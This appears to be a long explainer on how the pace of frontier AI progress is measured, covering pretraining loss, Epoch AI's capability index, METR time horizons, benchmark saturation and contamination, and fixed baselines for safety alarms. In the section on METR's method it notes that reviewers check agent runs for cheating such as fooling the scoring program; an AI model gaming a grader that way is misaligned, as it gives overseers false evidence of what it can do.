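# Is frontier AI progress slowing? How the pace is measured and how limited access distorts it

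## What "frontier", "progress" and "slowing" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given date. Most are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can then write, program, answer questions and operate a computer. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest models, and developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. How fast the models improve matters to the investors who pay for them, to governments and to researchers who worry about their safety. People who argue about that speed often mean different things by it, and some of the disagreement goes away once they define their terms.

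### How developers make a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal connections whenever the prediction is wrong. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has never seen, so a lower loss is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, developers give the model problems and reward the answers or actions that succeed. After training, more computing power can also improve a model's answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they reply, and more computing at that point tends to improve the reply.

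*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other methods as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. But one stage can advance while another does not. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, with its o3, from April 2025. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the same shift across the industry, with improvements since January 2025 coming increasingly from later training and from computing at the time of use,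 and less from model size alone.

Then pretraining itself sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on its models' loss on held-out code from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

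This is a problem for forecasts that depend on gains from one stage running out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, modelled capability as a base part, mostly from pretraining, multiplied by a reasoning part. Each part follows an S-curve, climbing quickly until a turning point and then levelling off. Their fit put the turning point in November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for the reasoning part, after which progress would need new breakthroughs. OpenAI's figures, which came out nine months later, suggest the opposite for the base part. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that pretraining has not hit a limit, but they measure loss on one company's code, which is not what Ge and colleagues modelled.

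### The public and the internal frontier

The public frontier is the most capable model that anyone can use, free or paid, on a given date. The internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has, released or not. By definition, the internal frontier is never behind the public one, and outsiders seldom know how far ahead it is.

OpenAI's loss record runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public can use, and, unusually, also includes one internal model. Cotra and colleagues drew the internal model as a hollow square and left it out of their fitted trend, so the sevenfold figure does not depend on it.

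Either frontier can pause while the other advances. If a company holds back a finished model for six months, the best model it offers the public stays the same while its research continues. When it releases the model, the public frontier jumps, even if the company made no particular research advance that week.

### Four claims that "AI is slowing" can make

Someone who says that AI is slowing may mean any of these:

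- The level has stopped rising. The newest models are no better than the ones before them.
- The rate has fallen. Models still improve, but by less each year.
- Returns per unit of computing have fallen. Each further improvement takes more computing than the last.
- Useful effects have stopped growing, whatever the models can do in tests.

A single better model refutes the claim that the public frontier has stopped rising, but that claim was almost true for most of a year after March 2023. The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into an estimated score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model eleven months later, scored 126.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The top score then rose to 150 by August 2025 and 162 by June 2026, so the flat period did not predict later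 progress.

Growth can slow while the total keeps reaching new highs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at the slower rate, the computing power sold each quarter still more than doubled every year. Capability gains, by contrast, sped up over the same period, with Epoch AI finding that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024.

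Returns on computing are harder to define, because two ways of counting them give opposite results. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, while the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. Each year's 14 points therefore took about five times as much training computing as the previous year's. By that measure returns have fallen steeply, even though neither the level nor the rate of progress has fallen. But returns have doubled if they are counted as points per tenfold increase in computing. Reasoning models gained about 20 points per tenfold increase, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year against the same fivefold growth, or about 9 points per tenfold increase. (Neither figure isolates the effect of computing, because better methods and longer reasoning also contributed.) According to *From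 AGI to ASI* (2026), continued exponential growth in effective computing could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between.

Capability can rise quickly while a measure of its useful effects barely changes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that where models overtook human experts on a well-defined task, they often went from well below the experts to level with them or better in one to two years. The corresponding change in human work was barely visible in labour-market data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found no effect on overall employment, only some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. That evidence predates December 2025, and an effect too small to see in one statistic may still be growing.

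### Technical and deliberate slowdowns

A slowdown is technical if developers put in as much effort as before but make less progress, and deliberate if they choose to reduce their effort or a government makes them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this decision as a choice about how a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes models stronger and safety research. "Full speed" is the path the developer follows with its usual split and no regulation. Moving computing power from making models stronger to safety research slows progress even without a technical obstacle.

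A deliberate slowdown and a technical one can look the same on a chart. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to support a system of shared limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. Under such a system the loss curve would fall to the limit and flatten, as if pretraining had stopped working, but capabilities might well keep rising. Lorica reports two worries from Anthropic: that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of RL, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. To tell the two kinds of slowdown apart, an outsider would need to know what developers had promised and how they were using their computing power, which the chart doesn't show.

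### Why the answer depends on the scale

Two people who agree on the claim and the frontier can still disagree because they use different units. For example, the evaluation organisation METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

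Suppose a model starts with a horizon of half an hour and the doubling continues without any change of pace. METR links the horizon to success with a formula that Ge and colleagues restate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply p drops as tasks get longer. With β = 1, chosen for simplicity, the formula reduces to p = h / (h + t). The last column gives p for a fixed test on which every task takes an expert eight hours.

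| Month | Horizon in hours | Doublings so far | Score on the eight-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 21 | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| 28 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 35 | 16 | 5 | 67% |
| 42 | 32 | 6 | 80% |
| 49 | 64 | 7 | 89% |
| 56 | 128 | 8 | 94% |

All three columns describe the same steady process. Growth is exponential when measured in hours, with half an hour added in the first seven months and 64 hours in the last seven. It is a straight line when counted in doublings, as on a logarithmic axis. It is an S-curve when expressed as a percentage, and the gain per step shrinks from 17 points in the middle to 5 at the end.

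People do mistake the end of a benchmark's S-curve for a slowdown. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. It infers diminishing returns. But frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, and Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of its questions have errors in the answer key, so only a few points are left to gain, however good the models become. The fall in yearly gains is therefore very weak evidence of diminishing returns.

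The scale also affects which curve seems to fit. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. In a separate, simpler fit, Ge and colleagues ran a single S-curve through the horizon itself, where the few strongest models have the most influence, and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and later models have exceeded it. A curve of this shape rises only as much after its turning point as before it, so the horizon could double only once more from that point. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. That is more than a doubling in ten weeks, though the margins of error at such lengths are wide.

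Lewis draws a more radical conclusion from the same pair of models, arguing that AI capability has no natural unit, so tests can rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are. In minutes, the step from one model to the other was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd. In doublings, it was about 1.3. If Lewis is right, claims about the rate of progress or about returns depend on the choice of scale, although the claim that the level has stopped rising does not, because changing the scale never changes the order of the models. Claims that depend on the scale still make sense with a stated scale and a reason for choosing it (an employer, for instance, cares about hours of work), but "progress has slowed" means very little without one.

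### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Calling a rate of progress high or low requires choosing an earlier rate to compare it with. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to define a common alarm for AI that speeds up AI research. The companies' thresholds differ. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's refers to double the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". As a minimum that would fit all three, Anterola and colleagues propose progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

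They write C for a model's capability score and t for its date, and compare each of a company's frontier models with an earlier one:

rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

The alarm goes off when rₙ / r₀ is 5 or more and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline r₀ is the slope of the company's scores over a fixed period, such as 2018–2024 or 2024 alone.

The baseline is fixed because a moving one can hide large changes in pace. Suppose progress runs at 10 points in the first year, then 20, 40 and 80. Measured against the first year, the ratio reaches 8 in the fourth year and the alarm goes off. If the baseline instead moves up to the previous year each time, the ratio is always 2 and the alarm does not go off. A moving baseline can hide a slowdown too. If the rate drops by a tenth every year, each year looks only slightly worse than the last, but after seven years progress is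 at less than half its original speed.

The choice of period matters in practice too. Anterola and colleagues tested their rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's documentation of April 2026. The scores are from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which is not comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos scored 161, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline, the slope from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.66, well short of 5. But the slope from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 on the same scores was only about 9.4 points a year, and with that baseline the ratio would have been about 4.7. Someone who chose the baseline after seeing the scores could make the result look routine or nearly alarming.

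A comparison period fixed in advance can still be the wrong one, and the choice can determine whether progress appears to be slowing. The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 for models with it. A drop to 10 points a year would be a slowdown to someone who started counting in 2025 but an acceleration to someone who started in 2023.

### Three questions to ask of any indicator

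Any acceleration in AI progress may not extend far beyond work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though its data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

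More frequent releases alone can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran its analysis with values interpolated between releases and reached the same conclusion. New benchmarks, better tools and more computing during the test can also raise or lower a trend.

Measures of progress differ in which models they cover. Epoch AI's index follows models by release date, but a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date a model became available inside the company, though companies do not always publish it. OpenAI's loss record includes an unreleased model, but it covers only one company and one kind of text. A flat line on either measure would not show what unreleased models other developers have.

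## Benchmark scores and the indices that combine them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most published claims about the pace of AI progress are based on comparing the scores of new and old models on one or more benchmarks. Scores are easy to collect and plot, but they can rise, or stop rising, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the models are.

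### How a single test misleads

Most benchmarks stop being informative because the best models all score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this saturation tends to happen within one to three years. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it ranked first among the 146 models that Epoch AI tracked, but it solved only 18% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. About a year later, Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.1* lists a best score of 96% on the same test and ranks GPT-5.1 70th of 247 models. The record rose by 78 points in that time and can now rise by four at most. Yearly gains on ARC-AGI-2 will therefore shrink sharply, as they did on MMLU, however fast models improve.

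Faulty questions, like those in MMLU, can put the highest achievable score on a benchmark below 100%. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model would normally solve 60% of a test but has memorised a tenth of the questions. Its score is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%. Those four extra points would barely affect a trend if every model got them, but newer models may have seen more of the answers because copies of old tests spread across the internet, and that looks like progress. The best-known accusation of 2025 concerned Meta's Llama 4. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*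 (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), critics said that Meta may have trained the model on benchmark test data, which Meta disputed. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without seeing the training data, and Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent.

A developer can also train for a test without ever seeing its questions, by practising on material that resembles them. Critics also accused Meta of a version of this, saying it had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings (Meta disputed that too). Singh and colleagues provide firmer evidence in a 2025 analysis, summarised by Stanford HAI. They found that extra training data in the style of conversations on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, can raise a model's scores on tests derived from Arena. Such gains may reflect practice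 on Arena-style questions more than general improvement. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this kind of training contributes more to the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, than to those of closed models.

Finally, scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Stanford HAI cites cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported, among them OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Both results can be correct in such cases, since the testers may have used different settings. Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro suggest how much this can matter. OpenAI released both on the same day in April 2026, and Pro spends more computing on each answer. They score 158.7 and 161.7 on the ECI. The margins of error overlap, but the frontier normally takes about two and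 a half months to gain three points. If a tester moved to a larger budget halfway through a series, the trend would show a jump that didn't come from better models.

### What a tight race says about pace

Arena's ranking has no maximum score, so it can't saturate in the way an exam does. Visitors compare answers from two models and choose the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the standard Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

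P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In March 2026 Stanford HAI found four companies within 25 points: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. By the formula, Anthropic's model would win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's. In the previous year's report the top four spanned roughly 97 points, so the leader would have won about 64% of votes against the fourth.

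A narrowing gap between companies' scores could mean that progress is slowing, but it could equally mean that followers are catching up faster, and you can't tell which from the ranking alone. If one company trails another by a fixed number of months, the gap in their scores equals that delay multiplied by the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other on its scale, at a time when the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a delay of a little over four months. If every company had doubled its pace and kept the same delay, the gap would have doubled to 0.4.

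The level of the top rating is more useful. It rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, and a 181-point difference means the newer model would win about 74% of votes against the older one. This probably understates the change, because voters can only reward differences they notice, and two good answers to an everyday question look much alike. The ECI, which relies on harder tasks, ranked the four companies differently at about the same time. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI's best model scored highest, at 156.2, and xAI's scored lowest, at 152.1.

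Selection effects could also produce gaps as small as 22 points. Singh and colleagues argue that companies can test model variants privately on Arena. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will, on average, be about 15 points too high, so publishing only that variant would make up most of the gap between fourth place and first.

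A plateau in one company's scores is even weaker evidence of a slowdown. Meta's Arena rating stopped rising in early 2025, which Stanford HAI attributes to a lack of competitive releases. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 152.6 on the ECI, compared with 133.0 for Llama 4 Maverick from a year earlier.

### How the ECI joins many tests

The ECI gets round saturation by putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues start from a simple assumption, that a model's score on a test rises in proportion to its capability except that it can't go below 0% or above 100%. Smoothing the two corners gives an S-curve:

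expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is high when all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard. The score s rises with C at a rate of α × s × (1 − s), which is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%.

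The table shows what the same improvement, from C = 3 to C = 4, does to the score on four different tests.

| Difficulty D | Slope α | Score at C = 3 | Score at C = 4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 8 | 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 18% | 82% | 64 |

Anyone looking at only one test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped if it was the first, or that there had been a breakthrough if it was the last.

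The formula also works in reverse, turning a score into a distance between model and test:

C − D = (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

With α = 1, going from 96% to 98% is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. The reversed formula can also be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test with D = 0 and α = 1, so its capability is 1. A middle model scores 95% on the easy test, so its capability is about 3. It scores 27% on a hard test, so if that test also has α = 1, its difficulty is about 4. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is about 5, four units above the old model.

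The example also shows that the method can be sensitive to a single score. If the middle model had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the estimates of its capability, the hard test's difficulty and the new model's capability would all be half a unit higher. That is nearly a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, yet a few faulty questions could account for the two-point difference. In the real data, many models usually connect any two tests, so one result matters much less.

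C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them for all models and tests at once by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out models with three results or fewer. The public index now draws on Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks.

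The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. One original unit equals roughly 24 points on the public index, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

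Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't capture everything a model does. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explains 81% of the variation on average. The errors are systematic: Claude models do better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on the image test. Difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

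### Why Epoch AI's trend estimates changed

Epoch AI's first estimate of the trend covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 records, tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines met, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it. Epoch AI then repeatedly resampled the dataset at random and found 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, so the speed-up looks fairly secure. The date is less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

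By September 2026 Epoch AI was grouping models by type instead of by date and fitting a trend line to each of the two groups. One line covers ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the other covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Their slopes are the 6 and 14 points a year mentioned earlier. Epoch AI had also added newer data and dropped models from before 2023, whose scores are very uncertain (the margin of error for DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, is 27 points wide).

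The biggest difference is that the new lines don't have to meet. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other on the day OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A method that forces them to join will tend to put the break in the first half of that year, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model, as the first estimate did.

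But the split by type hides a second reason for the early date, which is that models without reasoning also sped up. Their best score was flat for a year after GPT-4, then rose by 11 points in twelve months. The figure of 6 points a year averages those two periods. Reasoning models clearly raised the frontier, but part of the acceleration had started without them.

Claude Fable 5 set an index record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model released in July or the first half of August beat it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came close, at 161.1 and 161.6. In late August, this could have looked like a plateau. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then broke the record, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, broke it again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Astra at 169 and Fable 5.2 at 174.

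Epoch AI's September trend line gives a score of 167.9 for the day Fable 5.2 came out, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The new score is just above that interval and about five months ahead of the trend line. If the old trend still held, roughly one new record in twenty would land that high by chance. Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that the index could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, so scores from early 2027 should show whether Fable 5.2 was an outlier.

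New scores are also provisional. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever results come in, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* first gave Astra 166, three points lower than its November score. Part of the difference may come from a new statistical method, which Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) introduced to give better-justified margins of error. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The method can also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

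### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

A curve with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit past data better, so a good fit to the past is poor evidence that progress has sped up. In its April 2026 study Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted scores that they had not been fitted to. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
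- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from results on individual mathematics questions, including competition problems and the research-level test FrontierMath
- a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks that showed no acceleration

To each it fitted eight candidate curves, where y is the measure and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
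|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Line with at most one break | Break placed automatically | One change of pace, or none |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
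| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t nears t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison until it reached the end of the data. The main measure, which it chose in advance, was the average size of the error over the next six months. To see whether a single AI model decided the outcome, it dropped observations one at a time and checked whether the ranking of the curves changed. It ran all these tests on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

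The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On those measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate. Curves that are close in 2025 can give very different forecasts for 2028. The reasoning split also had an advantage, because Epoch AI knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important and used that knowledge when choosing the candidate curves.

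A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best, though the record from before reasoning models is short and could hide a change of pace. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used their recent reinforcement learning to train models to work within the test's tight limits on attempts and tools.

### Objections to the index

Lewis's argument that capability has no natural unit applies to the ECI because its units depend on the S-curve. With α = 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, on every benchmark, only because Ho and colleagues chose that curve. Other curves fit about as well. Lewis cites a comparison in their paper in which the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%. Lewis considers the choice between such curves fairly minor, since even replacing each model's score with its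 rank doesn't change the broad picture. The more serious problem is the assumption that all benchmarks share one shape. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

Epoch AI answers in its published notes on the index that the scale is linear. It says a 10-point rise should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140, and that changes in slope do indicate faster or slower progress, although other things people care about need not rise in step with the ECI. This mostly restates the assumption rather than defending it. Still, some of the evidence doesn't depend on the units. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning beat that until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. The two scores are close enough that their order could be wrong, but if the order is right, the five-month lead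 holds on any scale. The acceleration itself would disappear only if each point above about 137 were worth less than half as much as a point below it.

Lewis offers a possible reason for a discount of roughly that size. Benchmark makers design tests to separate the models of their day, and after 2023 they produced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were training models for those skills. By Lewis's estimate, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that Epoch AI applies. WeirdML, which shows no acceleration, separates them less sharply. The newer tests might therefore account for part of the 2024 speed-up.

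The index becomes biased if the new, sharper tests also reward a different mix of skills, so that "capability" means something closer to "reasoning" at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Sharper tests alone don't bias it, because the slope α is designed to correct for sharpness. Lewis rightly calls the evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if tests had only become sharper and the formula had handled it correctly, or if old tests look blunt only because most of the models that took them scored near the maximum.

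Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. To address the related worry that developers publish only flattering results, it says it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. It accepts that training for particular benchmarks can inflate some scores. These replies don't fully answer Lewis, because current models by definition still have room to improve on an unsaturated benchmark.

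Epoch AI largely agrees with the objection that mathematics and programming dominate, and says in its April study that it would like to add benchmarks from other fields. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which can rank models differently. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee gave it a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

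Scores have also risen fast on some other kinds of test. GPT-5.1 solved 19% of a set of mystery-game puzzles, and the best score Epoch AI now lists is 95%. On a set of chess puzzles, GPT-5.1 solved 42%, and the best listed score is now 83%. But a computer can check these answers too, so the scores don't show whether progress has also sped up on work that a person has to judge.

### Anthropic's version of the index

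Anthropic's version of the ECI, usually called the AECI, uses the same formula. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside reference page about the institute, Anthropic adapted the institute's code and combined about 300 models, mostly from the institute's public data, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

Using internal tests lets Anthropic score a model before releasing it and add harder tests as soon as the old ones saturate. Unpublished questions are also less likely to end up in training data by accident. But few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, and only those models link the two sets of tests on one scale, as the middle model did in the example with the easy and the hard test. A small error in their results would shift the score of every model that Anthropic tested mainly on its internal tests.

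This is why AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 145 on Anthropic's scale and 150 on Epoch AI's, but the difference doesn't mean that the two organizations disagree about the model. Outsiders can't recompute the AECI because they don't have the internal tests. They don't have exact AECI scores either, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on values read off Anthropic's chart, as do Anterola and colleagues.

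## How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI capability in hours of human work, a unit that is easier to understand than an ECI score, although people often misread it. Its chart of rising time horizons is probably the most widely shared picture of AI progress, and the *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

### How METR measures a time horizon

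*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. In a post of the same title (2025), METR explained that the length of a task is a useful guide to its difficulty because AI agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps.

METR begins with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

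METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task usually gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, times of one, two and twelve hours have an ordinary average of five hours but a geometric mean of just under three. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure.

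METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and see the results, and adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks. The model attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as fooling the scoring program, before METR counts the successes.

The last step is to fit the S-curve from the first section, which links the chance of success p to the human time t. With logarithms to base 2, it becomes

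ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how much each doubling of task length lowers its chance of success. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.56 and gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

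### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

A model's ten-hour horizon is measured by how long the tasks take a person. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model itself would usually work for less than ten hours.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the professionals it times also start with no knowledge of the project, like a freelancer or someone in their first week. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so ten hours on METR's scale may be much less than ten hours of that employee's normal work.

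The model's chance of success also varies from one ten-hour task to another, even if it averages 50%. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives a model the same kind of task every day may therefore find that the model nearly always succeeds or hardly ever does.

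Many small jobs don't add up to a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It uses "long task" to mean work such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

Finally, the measured horizon applies only to the kinds of work tested. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but a horizon measured on software tasks cannot show that.

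### How fast the horizon doubles

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so small differences in the doubling time greatly change annual growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
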